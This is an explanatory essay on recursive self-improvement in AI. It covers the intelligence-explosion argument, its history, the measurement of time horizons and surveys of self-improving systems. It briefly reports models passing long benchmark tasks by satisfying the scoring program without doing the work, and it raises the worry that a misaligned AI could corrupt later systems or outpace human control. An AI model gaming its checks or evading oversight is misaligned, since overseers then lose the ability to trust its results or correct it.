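# How a modest general AI could be improved step by step, and the risks of recursive self-improvement

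## The argument and the ideas needed to follow it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI helps to build a better AI, which is then better at building the next one. According to an old argument, the process could start with a weak system. An AI that could learn and carry out a wide range of intellectual tasks would be a breakthrough even if it did most of them badly, because its developers could keep upgrading it, as they do with other software. At some point it might become good enough to help with the upgrades. The work would then go faster, each new version would help more, and AI might go from weak to far beyond human ability in a short time.

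Researchers disagree about whether this would amount to an intelligence explosion, meaning an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and twenty colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, think it is possible but call their evidence preliminary. They also judge that the gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to set one off.

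### What "general" and "modest" mean

"General" refers to breadth. Researchers have no agreed definition, according to the preface to the book *Artificial General Intelligence*, which loosely defines a general system as one that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve new ones. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is not general by this definition.

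"Modest", or "weak", refers to ability. Picture a system that can pick up bookkeeping, an unfamiliar board game and a little programming, and is about as good at each as a trainee in the first week. That system is general, and it is weak. (Philosophers use "weak AI" for something different, a machine that only simulates thinking.)

An AI's abilities are also uneven, so "modest" describes a mix of strengths and weaknesses more than a point on a scale. Chan and colleagues note that in 2023 the best AI systems could complete only AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds, but by 2026 they could complete some that take hours or days. Yet GPT-6, one of the strongest models of 2026, still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at its developer, OpenAI, can finish.

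### How developers make a model, and what they can improve

Most of today's leading AI systems are built around a large language model. This is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose the network's layout and set the initial weights more or less at random. In the main training run, the network receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the fragment that did come next slightly more probable. After trillions of fragments, the network has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help it predict text. Training runs for leading models can take three months or more.

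The resulting model predicts text well but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers. They also have it attempt problems in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, and reinforce whatever led to success. Finally, they add a scaffold, which is ordinary code that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. A model can write a program without a scaffold, but it needs one to run the program, read the error message and try again.

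Nearly every part of this can be improved. A better network layout or training algorithm lets a model learn more from the same text. Developers can clean up the training data or have existing models write more of it. They can put more computing power into the main run or continue training a finished model. They can rewrite the scaffold in an afternoon. Chipmakers can supply faster chips or more of them.

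Chan and colleagues sort these changes into software (data, algorithms, code and the way a company runs its research) and hardware (the quality and quantity of chips). A company can use a better model in its own research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. This difference in timing is why much of the recent debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, which better algorithms, data and code would drive on their own while the stock of chips stays fixed.

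The abilities of present-day models lie mostly in their weights, which are produced by training rather than written by hand. An AI that works on improving AI therefore proposes a change to the training or the scaffold, runs an experiment and looks at the result, roughly as a human researcher does. Older writing on the subject often describes an AI improving itself by rewriting its own source code, which fits present-day models badly.

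Compute and algorithmic efficiency recur throughout the debate. Compute is the computing power used to train models, run experiments and run finished models. Algorithmic efficiency, written *A*, measures how little compute is needed to reach a given ability. Suppose a company needs 1,000 chips for 100 days, or 100,000 chip-days, to train a model that passes a certain exam. A year later, its researchers find a method that produces an equally good model in 50,000 chip-days, so *A* has doubled. The company can train the same model with half the compute, or it can use the full 100,000 chip-days and get a model that would have needed 200,000 under the old method. Similarly, if the compute needed to run a model halves, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it, which matters a good deal once the copies can do research.

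Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone have recently doubled training efficiency about every four and a half months. *A* is an imperfect measure, though. It captures reductions in the compute needed to train existing abilities well, but it is much worse at capturing new abilities that no earlier model had, whatever compute was used. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to weigh these two kinds of progress against each other.

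### Where the idea came from

The idea of starting with a modest machine is older than the idea of an intelligence explosion. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested that researchers build a "child machine" and educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. Turing (1950) did not expect the first one to be good. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another, with human judgment replacing natural selection and working faster. In a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he added that thinking machines, once started, would probably not take long to overtake their makers.

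The statistician I. J. Good came up with the feedback loop and the phrase "intelligence explosion". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) reasoned that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. He started from a machine far above human level, so he didn't discuss the stage where the AI is still modest.

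Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, put the feedback into equations in 1985. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) places his work in a little-known early literature by computer scientists. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its most famous name, the technological singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that smarter-than-human entities would create still smarter ones ever more quickly, and wrote that he would be surprised if the first smarter-than-human entities arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

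The idea of a modest beginning returned around 2001 with the "seed AI" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) took as his default scenario a single AI, designed for self-improvement, that becomes superintelligent. *Seed AI*, on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a program that starts with minimal intelligence and reaches human level or beyond by repeatedly rewriting its own code without human intervention. A looser definition, which suits present-day systems better, is a starting system, possibly far below expert human level, that can take part in its own improvement, whether or not people also take part.

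Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the subject to a wide readership with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Much of the book is about the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and how long it would last. The terms for takeoff speed have changed over the years. On the scale Yudkowsky set out in 2001, a slow takeoff took months or years and a hard one took weeks or hours, so some of what researchers now call an intelligence explosion would have counted as slow.

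In 2025 and 2026, AI companies began to include the idea in their plans. Chan and colleagues write that frontier AI companies now aim to automate AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. They cite Anthropic's June 2026 report on its progress toward recursive self-improvement. Two months later, *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing each other to do so.

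### The argument as five premises

The argument contains at least five separate claims, and the evidence for them varies greatly, yet people tend to accept or reject them all together.

1. Developers can improve a modest general AI in many steps.
2. AI can do the work of improving AI.
3. Each gain helps enough with the next to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding more.
4. No other input holds the process back.
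5. The ceiling on AI ability lies far above human level.

Premise 2 is a matter of degree. Ord applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, and he includes loops whose gains soon die out. We therefore learn little from hearing that a company practises recursive self-improvement unless we also know how much of the work people still do. The extreme case is the closed loop, an improvement cycle in which no human chooses the goals, judges the results or approves the changes. An AI that writes most of a company's code while people decide what to build is far from a closed loop, even though it may already speed up the company's research.

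The argument depends most on premise 3. In 1950 Turing used an analogy that fits this sort of question, although he was discussing ideas in a mind, not machines that build machines. A neutron that enters a small atomic pile causes a disturbance that dies away. If the pile is large enough, the same neutron sets off a reaction that grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were like the small pile, because an idea that goes in produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He wondered whether a machine could be like the large one.

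For AI research, the matching quantity is the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of researchers' total effort. Suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas have also become harder to find, so keeping up the same pace takes more researchers. If *r* is 2, it takes about 1.4 times as many, so progress speeds up. If *r* is one half, it takes four times as many, so progress slows. The dividing line is an *r* of 1. This assumes full automation, so a high *r* does not by itself mean that the acceleration has begun.

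AI progress also depends on more than researchers, human or artificial. Experiments take compute, training takes data, and a few tasks that only people can do might limit how fast everything else goes. The generation time is how long one full turn of the loop takes, from one system to its improved successor. If a training run takes three months, the generation time is at least that long unless developers can avoid the run, for instance by further training a model they already have. Premise 4 is that none of these constraints stops the process. If it holds along with premises 2 and 3, the result is self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up through its own feedback, with no growth in human labour or compute. Chan and colleagues treat this as a necessary condition for a software intelligence explosion.

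An intelligence explosion also requires that AI can improve far beyond human level. Computing has physical limits, and *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches them, but how much progress is possible before then is unknown. If AI could become only slightly better than the best human researchers, the first four premises could all be true and progress would still plateau after a short burst. AI at that plateau might still change the world, since a great many copies could run at once, but it would not far surpass human intelligence in the way Good envisioned.

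A person could accept all five premises and still expect things to go well, because none of them is about harm. That the process would be dangerous is a separate claim with its own evidence. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good calls the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge thought this too comfortable and answered that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. By the time Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an institute existed with the stated aim of reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

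More specifically, Ord worries that faster progress in AI abilities could outpace both safety research and society's capacity to respond. Ord also worries that a single misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could deliberately corrupt every later system. Neither danger strictly requires all five premises. For example, progress that sped up for two years and then stalled could still be too fast for a legislature to respond in time.

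Premise 1 can be true even if the others are false. There is plenty of evidence that AI keeps getting better, and it is easily mistaken for evidence for the whole argument. Engineers have improved computer chips in small steps for decades, and Chan and colleagues point out that better chips power better tools for designing chips. Despite this feedback loop, progress did not explode. People still did much of the work, and it took more and more of them to keep up the same rate of progress. A modest general AI could improve in the same way. Human researchers might upgrade it for decades, using each version to help build the next, until it was far more capable, without the pace ever getting out of their control.

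## Why a modest general AI could be improved in many steps

The main reason to expect steady improvement in a weak general AI is that it is software. Its developers can copy it, stop it, change it and undo the change. They can do all of this from the first day, however badly it performs, because these operations work on any software.

Turing had a practical reason for starting with a weak machine. He estimated that at his own rate of programming, about sixty people working for fifty years might write an adult mind by hand, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Raising a child machine looked like far less work. Hall (2007) estimated that it would take some fraction of one adult's time over twenty years, less than 1% of the effort of programming the adult mind directly. Turing added that an experimenter who traced a weakness to its cause could probably think of a change to fix it.

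### What developers can do with software but not with a brain

An AI's simplest advantage over humans is that it can be copied. A human child takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become productive, and raising one in the United States costs more than $200,000 (Sotala, 2012, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*). A company can copy a trained AI about as easily as any other large file, and then pays only for the hardware to run it. The copies can work side by side, and each starts with everything the original knows.

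Improvements can also reach every copy at once. In a passage from his 2014 book, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases every so often, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. Today's language models fall well short of that, because a copy that works out something useful in one conversation doesn't normally pass it on unless it leaves a note or the developers train on the conversation. But once developers have improved the weights, they can give the new version to every user on the same day, whereas people each have to learn a new skill individually.

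Speed and memory are easier to increase in a computer than in a brain. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and Bostrom notes that a microprocessor runs some ten million times faster. This comparison overstates the computer's advantage, since a large neural network needs billions of operations to produce one word fragment. Still, developers can make an AI run faster with better chips or more efficient code. Sotala calculates that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year. People can hold about four or five things in mind at once, and nobody can raise that limit, but developers do increase the amount of text that a language model can take in at one time.

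The most useful advantage for improving an AI in many small steps may be the ability to experiment without much risk. Suppose a developer has an idea for making an AI better at arithmetic. The developer saves the current version, changes one thing in a copy, and gives both versions the same thousand problems. If the copy does clearly better, the change is the reason, because the two versions are otherwise identical. If it does worse, the developer deletes it and goes back to the saved version. Researchers who study people can't do this, because no two people are identical and nobody can restore a brain to an earlier state. Sotala describes the same procedure with thousands or even millions of modified copies, which go through long and intensive tests before the harmful and useless changes are thrown away.

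Testing takes time, though. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) reports a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games, or about a day on a home computer. Even 10,000 may be too few. If the new version wins 5,050 games and loses 4,950, there is about a one in six chance that it would do at least that well by luck if the two versions were equally strong. An AI that drafts research plans is harder to test than a chess program, because each test takes longer and the score is partly a matter of opinion. A change that helps with one kind of task may hurt another, so the developer has to test for that too.

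Developers can also edit software directly, at least in principle. Bostrom's example is a simulated brain in which researchers add neurons to one region and see what happens. How much such editing helps depends on how well developers understand the software. Sotala concludes that, apart from faster hardware and copying, nearly all the advantages of digital minds that he lists depend on those minds being easy enough to modify.

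### Why it matters that the system is general

A chess program has almost all of these advantages too, and narrow software has improved enormously. Sotala cites a production planning benchmark on which performance rose by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from better hardware and about 43,000 from better algorithms. But the planning software was no more capable of devising new algorithms in 2003 than it had been in 1988. A better chess program is likewise better only at chess, and its programmers have to find the next improvement themselves.

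A human infant, by contrast, can do hardly anything but can learn almost anything, and in 25 years it may be doing AI research. Its teachers achieve this without saved versions, identical copies or access to the brain's wiring. They then have to start again with the next infant, who inherits none of what the first learned.

Like an infant, a weak general AI would have broad potential, and like a chess program, it would be convenient to work on. If its developers make it better at reading, it can learn more from a programming manual. If it gets better at programming, it can write code for experiments, possibly including experiments on AI. Improving one skill can therefore improve the skills used in AI research, even if nobody intended that.

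Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, based the case for seed AI on a difference between evolution and human design. Evolution produced much specialised mental machinery before it produced general intelligence, so general intelligence had no part in designing the rest of the brain. Human designers could instead assemble crude versions of all the necessary parts into a complete but "imbecilic" mind, then use whatever intelligence it had to help improve the parts. Yudkowsky didn't think this avoided the hard problem of building general intelligence, because the system must have some intelligence before that intelligence can help. He warned against counting on exponential growth from an unintelligent core.

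Gains are uneven across tasks, however. Reinforcement learning, which trains models on checkable problems, has made them much better at programming and mathematics, but it is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested both kinds of work in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. So a general system can improve at the easily scored parts of research while falling behind on the rest.

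### Who does the improving

Discussions of seed AI often fail to distinguish between people upgrading the AI, the AI helping them, and the AI upgrading itself alone. The definition of seed AI on LessWrong assumes that it works alone. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which has the same title as his later book, seems to assume this too. In the essay, a "sufficiently advanced and easily modifiable" AI makes a smarter version of itself, which makes a still smarter one, and within weeks or hours the result is radically superintelligent. The seed AI in the book is less capable at the start. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion guide to the book, defines it as a modest AI that can become an impressive one by improving its own architecture. It is hard to see how a modest AI could do much of that alone at first.

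Yudkowsky's version is more gradual and, so far, closer to what has happened. At an early stage, the AI can improve a few of its own components, but by so little that the work is useful only as a measure of progress. Later it does a significant share of the work, although nearly all the overall progress still comes from the programmers' creativity. Later still, it makes the same kinds of improvements as the programmers, but less well. Yudkowsky also expected a weak AI to begin by improving small parts of itself, using clear performance measures supplied by people. Anthropic now routinely does something similar. Its June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, describes giving each new model a small training program and asking it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks.

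By late 2026, AI was helping to develop AI, though people still chose most of the goals. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

Premise 1 doesn't depend on any such help. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all the work of improving language models themselves.

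### The record of language models

According to Anthropic's report, the company's Claude Opus 3 model could complete software tasks in March 2024 that take people about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take people about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take them twelve hours.

These numbers are time horizons, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR's researchers first time human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then run a model on each task several times, about eight according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fit a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The curve can be written as

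*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* describes how steeply success falls off. The horizon is *h*. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

A model with a twelve-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert twelve hours. The model itself may finish much sooner, and it will still fail some short tasks. Most jobs need a higher success rate than half. If *β* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*, or two doublings shorter. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found a gap of about that size in METR's data. At the pace of progress then, models would reach 80% reliability on a task 14 months after they reached 50%.

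Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic now puts the doubling time at roughly four months. Its own three models appear to have improved faster still, going from four minutes to twelve hours in two years, which is about seven and a half doublings, or one roughly every three months. But starting from Claude Opus 3 makes the estimated doubling time shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out a year earlier, also had a horizon of four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Measured from GPT-4, the doubling time is nearly five months.

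METR's latest results continue the trend (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now around 3.6 months.

The measurements have problems, especially for the longest tasks. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to 12 after correcting a curve-fitting mistake, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Reviewers also found that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, for instance because the model had satisfied the scoring program without doing the task. METR added longer tasks in January 2026 but soon reported that the strongest models had nearly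 exhausted those too (METR, 2026). A tenfold rise in the horizon also may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* describes a kink, between about 2 and 30 minutes, in how difficulty grows with task length.

None of this comes close to accounting for a 180-fold increase. If the latest figures were double the true values, the trend would be only about four months behind where it appears to be. The bigger limitation is that most of the tasks are well-defined software tasks with checkable results, so the record is weaker evidence about messier work.

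Developers usually begin a new generation of models with a new training run, so Claude Opus 4.6 isn't Claude Opus 3 with two years of patches. They mostly carry over the code, the data, the tests and the staff's experience. Upgrading an AI in this sense can cost much more than copying a file.

Some upgrades don't require repeating the main training run. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed methods such as giving a model tools, prompting it differently, having it produce many answers and pick the best, and training it a little further. They compared these methods by estimating how much more compute the original training run would have needed to produce the same gain. Most methods were equivalent to increasing that compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. The extra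 training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. These estimates came from published benchmark results, and a method that helps on one benchmark may do little on another.

A more recent example is the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merged per day. It was flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting snippets for people to copy and paste. Claude's ability to run code depended on the scaffold as well as the model. The models were improving at the same time, so it isn't possible to say how much of the climb the scaffold caused.

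### Objections

The most obvious objection is that a trained network is opaque. A language model's weights are billions of unlabeled numbers, so a model with access to its own weights couldn't simply find a flaw and fix it. Sotala anticipated this difficulty, citing an argument that general intelligence may emerge from many interacting elements in ways that nobody can derive from the rules each one follows. In that case, he thought, an AI could still improve itself, though more slowly, by systematically trying out related designs.

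Developers already improve language models that way, and they rarely need to understand individual weights. The training code, unlike the weights, is ordinary text that an AI can read and edit like any other program. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. So the opacity of the weights doesn't refute premise 1, but it does mean that developers have to find out by experiment whether a change works, and they may miss side effects that their tests don't cover.

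The seed might also be a dead end, a weak system that improves for years and then reaches a limit imposed by its basic design. Anthropic acknowledges that more compute and data might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and that getting past that point might require replacing the Transformer, the network design behind all current leading models. The poor results on METR's judgment tasks fit this worry. Anthropic thinks a stall unlikely because everything it can measure has so far kept improving on the same curve. That is some evidence, but curves that eventually flatten look the same beforehand, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the trend continuing.

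Even if the Transformer is a dead end, today's chips, data, tests and programming tools would be useful for its successor, and today's models could help researchers look for it. Turing assumed that experimenters would discard one child machine after another. The possibility of a dead end is a stronger objection to the claim that progress will be smooth. Anthropic itself says that ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and the next one may not arrive when developers need it.

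The economist Robin Hanson doubts a more basic assumption of the seed AI story, that a few insights into the architecture of intelligence could make a small system far more capable. In the exchange with Yudkowsky published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he argued that a mind's ability comes mostly from content, meaning its accumulated knowledge and specialised skills, which a well-designed seed would still have to acquire.

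Language models give considerable support to Hanson's view. Their network design is compact, and they became useful only after training on trillions of fragments of human writing. But this supports premise 1 if anything, because content builds up in many steps and developers can copy it. A copied model keeps what the original learned, so it doesn't have to learn anatomy from the beginning as each medical student does. Hanson's view matters more for the dispute over speed, because a small, isolated project is less likely to overtake everyone else if its system needs a whole civilisation's worth of content.

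Language models have improved while companies spent more and more on compute, and perhaps that spending caused most of the improvement. Time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, when METR published its January 2026 update. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post written after that update, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. While that fraction is small, a company can increase the compute used for reinforcement learning very quickly by moving chips from other work, but once it is large, that compute can grow only about as fast as the company's total supply. By November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared, and horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

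Spending explains only part of the improvement. Algorithmic efficiency has also been rising quickly, as the estimate in Chan and colleagues shows, and the inexpensive methods that Davidson and colleagues reviewed need no new training run. But compute, algorithms and data have all grown together, so we can't tell from the time-horizon record how much each contributed. We also can't tell how far the upgrades would have gone with a fixed stock of chips, because no leading company has stopped buying chips.

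## What counts as recursive self-improvement, tested on real systems

Developers could carry out all the upgrades described so far without help from the AI. Recursive self-improvement requires the AI to help, and each improved AI to be better at helping than the one before. Suppose an AI helps to build a successor that translates Polish far better but is no better at AI research. The successor is an improvement, but it will not speed up the next round of work.

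### How people use the term

"Recursive self-improvement" has a broad and a narrow meaning, so people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether it has begun. Ord uses the broad meaning, which covers almost any AI contribution to building AI, whether the AI edits its own files or builds an entirely new system. His examples of partial automation go back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks, so in this sense recursive self-improvement is about ten years old. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, which hasn't happened yet. The company's timeline runs from people writing all the code to today's agents, which can run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, "closing the loop", is dated "20XX?".

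*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that some people apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which could include almost every technology in human history. To avoid this confusion, the paper focuses on self-sustaining acceleration instead. It distinguishes this from full automation, since progress can slow down even when AI does all the research.

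The broad meaning is more useful for examining actual systems, since nothing yet meets the narrow one. But it needs boundaries, and ordinary technological feedback is the hardest thing to exclude. Toolmakers have used machine tools to make better machine tools for two centuries, although people did all the designing. An AI that proposes a new training method does some of the designing itself. Some cases fall in between, such as a program that searches through thousands of possible circuit layouts, so this boundary is a matter of degree.

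A model that revises its own answer is easier to exclude from recursive self-improvement. The model drafts an essay, criticises the draft and writes a better one, but the next user gets the same model as before. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls this a task-local correction, in contrast to a persistent change to weights, memory or code, which also affects later tasks.

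Training a model on data it generated does leave a lasting change. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers, then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The improved model may write better reasoning in the next round, so each round can build on the last to some extent. But the training procedure, the problems and the answer key stay the same, and the model gets better at solving problems without getting better at devising training methods.

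*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which presents a self-improving system and lists others, uses a stricter test. A system must use evidence of its own performance to change its own data, scaffold or weights. The next round must start from the changed system, and the developers must report a measured result. Some famous examples fail this test because the AI was improving something other than itself.

### What is improved, and who checks it

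*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts them by what the system improves and how closed the loop is. In 393 of the papers, a system improves while in use, for instance by revising its answers or rewriting its scaffold. In 340, it improves through further training. Another 318 are about the evaluator, which is the method used to decide whether one version is better than another, such as a test program or a second AI acting as judge. Only 139 are about systems that do research themselves. The other 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

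How closed a loop is depends on who checks the changes. For example, an agent might rewrite the code that feeds data into a training run. If an engineer reads each change before accepting it, there is a human *in* the loop. If a test program accepts the changes and the engineer later reviews the results and decides whether to use them, the human is *on* the loop. If nobody reviews anything, the loop is closed. This definition is less strict than the fully closed loop described under premise 2, because a person may still have chosen the goal.

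In nearly all the papers, a person supervises the process. Of the systems Chen, Wang and Qu found, A-Evolve-Training came closest to an AI building its successor. It took over the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights. For four rounds over several weeks, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep, with no human involved. Its model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000. Partway through, the system detected that its development score was reaching record highs while its score on the outside test was not moving, and it began to treat a high development score as a bad sign. People had still chosen the objective and the range of changes it could try.

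The survey leans towards recent papers and can't include companies' unpublished work, where the most advanced loops are likely to be.

### What limits open-ended improvement

In their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu use the term "bounded self-refinement" for a system that improves against a fixed outside standard. In open-ended improvement, the system also changes the standard or the machinery that does the improving. Almost everything researchers have demonstrated is bounded. According to the survey, this is because a loop can be no better than its evaluator.

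Evaluators vary greatly in reliability. A proof checker never accepts a false proof, so a system can train on checked proofs for a long time without learning from false ones. Software tests are less reliable, because a program can pass them all and still be wrong. An AI judge is even less reliable, and a model's confidence in its own answer is the least reliable. Chen, Wang and Qu found that loops with better evaluators generally achieved more, though they describe this as a pattern they noticed, not a measured law.

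The Mirror Loop experiment tested the bottom of this scale by having models from three companies criticise and revise their own work ten times with no outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round was enough to raise the amount of new information again.

Training can make such problems permanent. A model that grades its own answers and learns from the grades will most strongly reward the mistakes it is most sure of. Models that train repeatedly on their own output stop producing rarer kinds of text and eventually degenerate. A model that sets its own problems may settle on a narrow range that earns rewards. Developers can prevent much of this by mixing in real data or independent checks, but nobody knows how much is needed.

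Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, similarly told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that the self-improvement loop may stop after one round if an AI can't tell whether what it has made is any good (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*).

These limits count against the idea that an AI could become brilliant by thinking in isolation, which some older writing about seed AI seems to assume. They matter less for an AI company, which has software tests, chips for experiments and many users. Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge that the limits they review don't rule out large effects from bounded improvement when people choose the direction. They also consider choosing the direction the hardest part to hand over. A system with an accurate evaluator can keep getting better at a task that is no longer worth doing, and nothing inside the loop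 would reveal this.

### Four borderline cases

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into instructions a computer can run, and many compilers can compile themselves. Suppose an engineer adds a trick to a compiler's source code that makes compiled programs run 10% faster. The old compiler translates the new source code, which produces a compiler that can apply the trick but is itself no faster. This compiler translates the same source code again and produces one that runs 10% faster. A third round changes nothing. The compiler did improve itself, but the engineer supplied the idea, and the gains stopped once the compiler had applied it to itself.

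Chip-design software contributes more, because it finds layouts that no engineer specified. The resulting chips can then run the same software faster, so it can search more layouts in a day and becomes slightly better at finding further improvements. But people still write the search method and decide what the chip should do, and each cycle takes years. This is closer to ordinary technological feedback than to an AI that designs its successor.

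AlphaZero, which Google's AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. A neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure looked ahead to find better ones. The network then learned to predict which moves the search chose and who won. A stronger network made the search stronger, which produced better games to train on. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, after about four hours of training, and its progress then flattened out. DeepMind's researchers had set the goal and written the search and the training procedure, and all three stayed the same during training. AlphaZero got better at producing its own training games, but this did not make it any more able to design another AlphaZero.

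The last case is a language model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the company's new programming model as "instrumental in creating itself". The team used early versions to monitor and debug the training run, find bugs in the scaffold and analyse test results. When a researcher wanted to know how much more work the model was doing per turn, the model wrote simple text-matching rules, ran them over the session logs and produced a report. This counts as recursive self-improvement by Ord's definition but not by Anthropic's, since OpenAI's staff decided what to build and used the model for parts of the work. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called the headline "Codex built itself" an overstatement, noting that other software companies use AI for similar jobs. OpenAI was impressed by how much the model had sped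 up its own development but gave no figure.

### How to tell whether the improver got better

Suppose a coding agent rewrites itself ten times, and its score on programming problems rises from 20 to 50. The later versions may have been better at rewriting, but the score could also have risen if every version was equally good at it and each started from the progress of the one before.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend a swap test. The tester gives version 1 and version 10 each a copy of the original agent to improve, with the same budget, then compares the resulting agents on new tasks. If version 10's copy performs better, version 10 is the better improver.

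An audit looked for this kind of evidence in 90 studies in which researchers described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Twenty-six claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four had compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point on equal budgets. One of the four, *MetaRSI / RSI2*, got a clear positive result. The original improver added 4.9 points to a system's score, while the updated one added 7.2 points to an identical copy. Only 22% of the studies had run the whole loop at least twice and checked the outcomes independently. The percentages are rough because an AI did the first pass of the audit, and when people rechecked a sample, they found about a fifth of the entries wrong. The count of improver comparisons is more reliable because an independent coder went through all of them.

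### Eurisko and the Gödel machine

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built Eurisko, the best-known early self-improving program, around 1980. His previous program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics using a few hundred rules of thumb. It rediscovered prime numbers, among other things, and then ran out of interesting results. Lenat thought the rules no longer suited the new concepts AM had reached, so he let Eurisko study and change its own rules. For instance, a rule might be to make a narrower version of any rule that was only occasionally useful. Each rule had a score for its worth, and Eurisko spent more time on rules with high scores.

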